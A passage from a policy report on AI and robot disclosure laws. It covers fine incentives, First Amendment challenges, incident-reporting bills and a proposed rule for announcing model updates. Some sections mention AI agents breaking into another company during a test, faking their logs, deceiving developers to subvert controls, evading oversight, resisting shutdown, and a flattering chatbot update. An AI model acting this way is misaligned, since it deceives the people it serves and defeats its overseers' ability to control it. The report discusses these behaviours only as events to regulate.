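Comparison was difficult even for restaurants, where every inspector used the same kind of form. The Transparency Policy Project notes that Daniel Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* drew on more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. AI developers have no common form, since each chooses its own tests and, in California, its own definition of a substantial change. Readers also need to know how much people used a model to interpret its number of incidents. Robots are easier to compare because stopping distances and contact forces have standard units, and readers can fairly compare companies'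 crash rates per mile if the companies drive on similar roads.

As for the cost of silence, take the company that loses $50 million when customers hear of a harmful update. If it breaks the law and says nothing, it has a 30% chance of getting caught, in which case it loses the $50 million and pays a fine F as well. Disclosure is the cheaper choice only if

0.3 × ($50 million + F) > $50 million

so the fine has to exceed about $117 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU's limit of 3% of worldwide turnover would be high enough for a company with a turnover of at least $3.9 billion, if the AI Office were willing to impose the maximum. A better chance of detection would help too. At 90%, a fine of about $5.6 million would do. Makers of machines can face harsher consequences than fines, as Cruise did when California suspended its permits, and under the UK's Automated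 Vehicles Act executives could go to prison.

It is too early to measure the effects of the new AI laws. By December 2026, California's had been in force for only eleven months, and New York's and Illinois's had not begun to apply. For comparison, Kesari, whose data ran to 2020, left out states that gave consumers a right to sue in 2017 or later because he had too little data from after the change. Researchers will also struggle to find a comparison group, because developers generally offer the same models in every state. An increase in reported incidents would prove little, for the same reason as in aviation. A more reliable measure would be one that does not depend on reporting under the laws, such as the number of break-ins by AI agents that victims detect themselves.

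## What are the objections, and how could a law meet them?

A badly designed disclosure law could help attackers, expose trade secrets, discourage testing or overwhelm a regulator with paperwork, and in the United States a court might strike it down. Legislators can meet a good part of each objection by choosing carefully who receives a notice, how soon and in how much detail.

### Attackers and competitors

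Anthropic raised a security objection when it explained its hidden limit on Claude Fable 5. It argued that visible notices help people who are probing a safeguard find its boundary. An incident report can be even riskier, because if a developer publishes exactly how an agent escaped from a test, strangers can try the same method on other companies' systems.

The usual answer is to restrict who gets the details. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models, and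 capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, but it is unclear how the companies use the agreement. These categories would leave out most ordinary product changes.

Secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena accept that some details are dangerous to disclose, but point out that outsiders, including employees of rival companies, asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack once it was public. A law could therefore require a public notice of what happened or changed, and a confidential annex on the method. Some risk would remain, because a government file of unrepaired flaws would be worth stealing. The annex should leave out working attack instructions until the developer has fixed the flaw, unless officials need them to protect someone.

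xAI has taken the trade-secret objection to court. It sued over AB 2013, the California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports its argument that revealing the sources, sizes and types of its datasets would amount to a "per se taking", meaning that the state would be seizing its property. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted their summaries without apparent difficulty, which makes it harder for xAI to show that the law would expose valuable secrets. The article takes more seriously the complaint that AB 2013 covers systems released before it was enacted.

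A rule on modifications could avoid that complaint by applying only to later changes. It would also reveal only the effect of a change, which competitors can often measure by buying the product. They can't do this with models that a company uses only internally, so the objection is stronger for those models. Notices about them should probably go to a regulator in confidence.

### Testing, repairs and trivial notices

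A company can't report a fault it hasn't found, so a duty to report bad results gives it a reason not to look. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger the duty, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies gain by skipping them or doing them badly. They would set minimum standards and let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that officials could learn from the results without penalising the companies that looked hardest. They also favour periodic reports. METR has argued that these would stop companies from rushing assessments just before a release.

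These measures help regulators more than customers. A hospital can't learn from an anonymous report which product to stop using, and a minimum set of tests will mostly cover faults that somebody has already thought of.

Disclosure could also delay a repair. If a carmaker had to give a month's notice before fixing faulty brakes, people would spend that month driving with them. The law should let the maker send an urgent repair immediately and give notice within, say, 24 hours. For incidents, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple first notice when a longer report would interfere with containing the damage. The full report would follow once the company had resolved the problem, or earlier if officials asked. The law also needs a final deadline for the full report, because without one some companies will never file it.

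One objection is that regulators would receive too many notices. California's emergency office has raised this problem, saying that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident reportable. How serious the problem is depends on the industry. Suppose ten AI developers each make 300 safety-relevant changes a year and an official needs half a day to read each notice. Reading all 3,000 would take 1,500 working days, or about seven people's time. If each developer sent separate notices for its 20 most important changes and listed the rest in four quarterly logs, the total would fall to 240 notices, or 120 days' work. But 2,000 robot makers sending 24 notices each would still occupy more than 100 officials. Most notices about robots should therefore go to the customers who have to act on them, and only the serious ones to the regulator.

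Arnold and Llerena suggest a related compromise, in which the law could require short reports for many kinds of event and long reports for only a few. They would also let an agency stop requiring reports for a category once it understood the risk. Dropping categories would need some care, as the FDA's hidden reports on surgical staplers showed. Grouped notices should go into a publicly searchable log, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.

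### Can a state compel a company to speak?

When a US law makes a company publish information about its product, the company can challenge it under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that courts may apply one of three tests, named after earlier cases or after how closely a judge examines the law:

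- Strict scrutiny requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. Few laws survive it.
- Intermediate scrutiny, or the *Central Hudson* test, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review covers disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive.

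On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while xAI's case continues. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, he found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help the public decide whether to use or rely on a model. He applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the lenient *Zauderer* test, which the Supreme Court has applied only to misleading advertising. He thought it too early to decide whether the law required more than necessary, but warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

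xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The judges appeared sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November, reported Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

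A climate case that the same court decided on 9 November may be a better guide for legislators. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) explains that two of the three judges let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court found that the state probably can't make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions. It also found that California's rule on climate-related financial risk probably violates the First Amendment, because the rule requires predictive and subjective judgments. A dissenting judge would have blocked the emissions rules entirely, and further review is possible.

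A notice that a robot now needs 3.5 metres to stop safely instead of 2.55 is like a company's report of its own emissions. The summaries of catastrophic risk that SB 53 requires are more like the climate-risk reports, because they involve predictions about rare events. California could reply that it asks developers to summarise assessments of their own products, which buyers may want to see. This distinction is reasonable, but a court might not accept it.

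Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments and to connect those facts to the product. A change notice that followed this advice would state what changed and by how much, but the maker would not have to say whether the product had become more dangerous. Readers would lose the maker's opinion on that question, which matters most to them, but a regulator could form its own opinion from the figures.

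### State rules and smaller firms

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Jay Obernolte's office, argues for one national standard to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". So far the state rules are fairly uniform, because California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a critical safety incident and a company can meet all three deadlines by meeting the shortest. Conflicts are more likely over modifications. If New York defined a substantial change by computing power and Illinois by behaviour, a developer would have to run two sets of checks on every update.

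Compliance also costs small firms proportionately more. In a 2025 letter to California's governor, OpenAI wrote that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." A year later, OpenAI asked California for stricter rules, and Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, raised a similar objection to the request. He argued that the extra staff, technology and committees could form a "moat" around established developers, but accepted that the protections might be needed anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

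Legislators usually answer concerns about the burden on small firms by exempting them. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill based on a framework that would cover only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). But revenue is a poor guide to danger, particularly for robots, because a start-up's robot can break someone's arm as easily as a large company's. For robots, a standard one-page disclosure form would be a better concession to small firms than an exemption.

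### The proposals on incidents

Most current proposals would change how developers report incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the research group published on 18 September 2026, makes seven recommendations:

- Require reports of near misses.
- Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
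- Make it easier to trace an action to the agent responsible.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Test safe harbours that reward early, candid reports.
- Make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report an event on what officials or the public could learn from it. They would require a report if the event was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in an area such as hacking or biology, or exposed a failure of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary.

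OpenAI made a narrower request on 21 August. The Next Web reports that it asked for SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. California's legislative session was almost over by then, and at the end of November Fischer and Presta still described the law's definition of an incident as narrow.

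Two bills in the House of Representatives would create a federal duty. Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would require an incident report within 72 hours of any of four triggers, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. Three of the triggers require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model's deception of its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* says the bill, as introduced, would also stop states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reports.

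Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report an incident. It covers models that try to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of weights, and several dangerous capabilities. Developers could send an initial report and add to it later, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The House Science Committee's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes another bill, which would set up a national database but leave reporting voluntary.

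The table applies five of these proposals to three events: an agent breaks into another company during a test, an agent fakes its logs but stays inside the test environment, and an update makes a chatbot flatter its users.

| Proposal | Break-in | Faked logs | Flattering update |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Yes | Probably, as a near miss | Only if it harms or nearly harms someone |
| Arnold and Llerena | Yes | Yes | Possibly, as a safety failure |
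| OpenAI | Yes | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, as loss of control | Yes, unless the test was designed to elicit it | No |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, as evasion of oversight | Probably, for the same reason | No |

Arnold and Llerena think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, could have a longer reporting deadline, while the FRONTIER Act requires a report within 72 hours for every critical incident. Requiring a short first notice within 72 hours and a full report a month later would largely satisfy both positions.

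None of the bills has passed. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senate negotiators discussed making developers prove that they take reasonable precautions, and blocking states from enforcing some of their own AI laws, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled two weeks later. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and their sponsors must reintroduce them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects passing legislation to be difficult, partly because President Trump has resisted anything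 that might hinder the industry.

### Safe harbours, investigations and fines

A safe harbour limits the penalties for a company that reports promptly and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also proposes sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

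The two work better together. Suppose that a company has a 30% chance of being caught if it conceals a harmful update. Disclosure would cost it $30 million in lost business and $20 million in fines for the fault itself. As in the earlier example, where the whole $50 million was lost business, an extra fine for concealment would have to exceed about $117 million to make disclosure cheaper. If a prompt report cancels the $20 million, disclosure costs only $30 million, and the extra fine F has to satisfy

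0.3 × ($50 million + F) > $30 million

so anything above $50 million is enough.

The protection could cancel fines for an honest mistake and stop an injured person from using the notice itself as proof of a defect, which would remove one reason for lawyers to advise silence. The injured person should still be able to claim compensation using other evidence. A company should lose the protection if it leaves out an important fact it knows, as Cruise did in its written report to NHTSA. GovAI sensibly suggests a pilot, since companies might otherwise learn to file vague reports just to qualify.

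A safe harbour relies on the company's own account, so serious cases also need an investigator whose scope the company doesn't control. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set the investigator's scope itself. GovAI recommends that the law require such investigations and specify which records the developer must keep. Companies may resist even routine scrutiny. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the audits and data-sharing in Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft.

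### A rule for modifications

None of these proposals would clearly require notice of an update that had not yet caused any trouble. The FRONTIER Act addresses modifications to models and safety frameworks. But its coverage depends partly on computing power, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, and an update can change a product's behaviour with very little computation. Senator Mark Warner's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) comes closer to a behavioural test, since it defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk. However, that definition determines which models the bill covers, not which changes their makers must announce.

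A rule based on behaviour could require notice when any of these conditions is met:

- On a required set of tests, a safety-relevant behaviour changes by more than a fixed amount in either direction.
- The maker deliberately adds, removes, loosens or tightens a safeguard.
- The maker retrains or replaces the default model in a product with more than a million users.

The fixed amount can't be too small. Suppose a chatbot refuses 10% of 1,000 test questions before an update, and the maker asks another 1,000 afterwards. Even if the update has no effect on how often the chatbot refuses, the two refusal rates will differ by more than one percentage point nearly half the time. They will differ by more than five points only about once in 5,000 comparisons, so five is a more practical threshold.

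The maker should compare each version with the last one it disclosed. Otherwise, five updates that each raised the refusal rate by three points could take it from 10% to 25% without any notice. Under this rule, the maker would have to give notice at the second update.

A regulator could set the minimum tests and keep some questions secret so that makers couldn't train their products to pass them. Before loosening a safeguard, makers would have to notify the people who need to prepare. They could give notice of other changes on release and of urgent repairs soon afterwards, and record minor changes in the quarterly log.

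#### The GPT-4o update

The tests would have caught the April 2025 update only if they had measured flattery. If a test had shown that the model now praised, say, 35% of bad plans instead of 20%, OpenAI would have had to give notice, and would probably have fixed the model first. But OpenAI had no such test, and a regulator might not have thought of one either.

The condition on retraining would still have applied. On 25 April, OpenAI would have had to announce that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model, partly on users' ratings. The notice would not have mentioned flattery, so it is doubtful that it would have protected anyone in the first two days. OpenAI was convinced by 27 April that something was wrong, so if the rule also gave makers 72 hours to correct a notice, the correction would have been due by 30 April.

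#### The hidden limit on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's limit affected about 0.03% of traffic, so the average score on a test of all requests would have changed by at most 0.03 percentage points. But the change might have been very large on requests about building frontier models. The rule therefore has to require separate measurements for each type of request.

Fable 5 also has no earlier version to compare it with, because the limit came with the model. Testers could instead compare the model with the safeguard switched on and off. The condition on deliberate safeguards is simpler, and it would cover the limit whatever the tests found.

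It is less clear what the notice should have contained. Anthropic could have argued that its system card already gave public notice. A separate, short notice would have been easier to find, but researchers would have needed a label on each weakened answer to know which ones to distrust. Such labels would also help people probe the safeguard, but where users may build on an answer, the benefit probably outweighs that drawback.

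#### The faster robot

If the maker raises the warehouse robot's speed near people from 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second, the robot must detect them from about 38% farther away. The speed increase is both a measured change in behaviour and a deliberate loosening of a safeguard, so the maker would have to warn the warehouse company in advance.

The answer is more debatable if the same update cuts the robot's reaction time to 0.19 seconds. The required distance then stays at 2.55 metres, so a test of distance alone would show no change. But if a scanner fails and the robot hits someone at full speed, it carries 1.5², or 2.25, times as much energy as before. The two changes would cancel out on most days, as the maker might argue, but the rule would still require advance notice because the maker has raised a speed limit and a collision could do more damage. An operator whose scanners are already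 set to four metres may not need to change anything, but will have to read the notice to find out.
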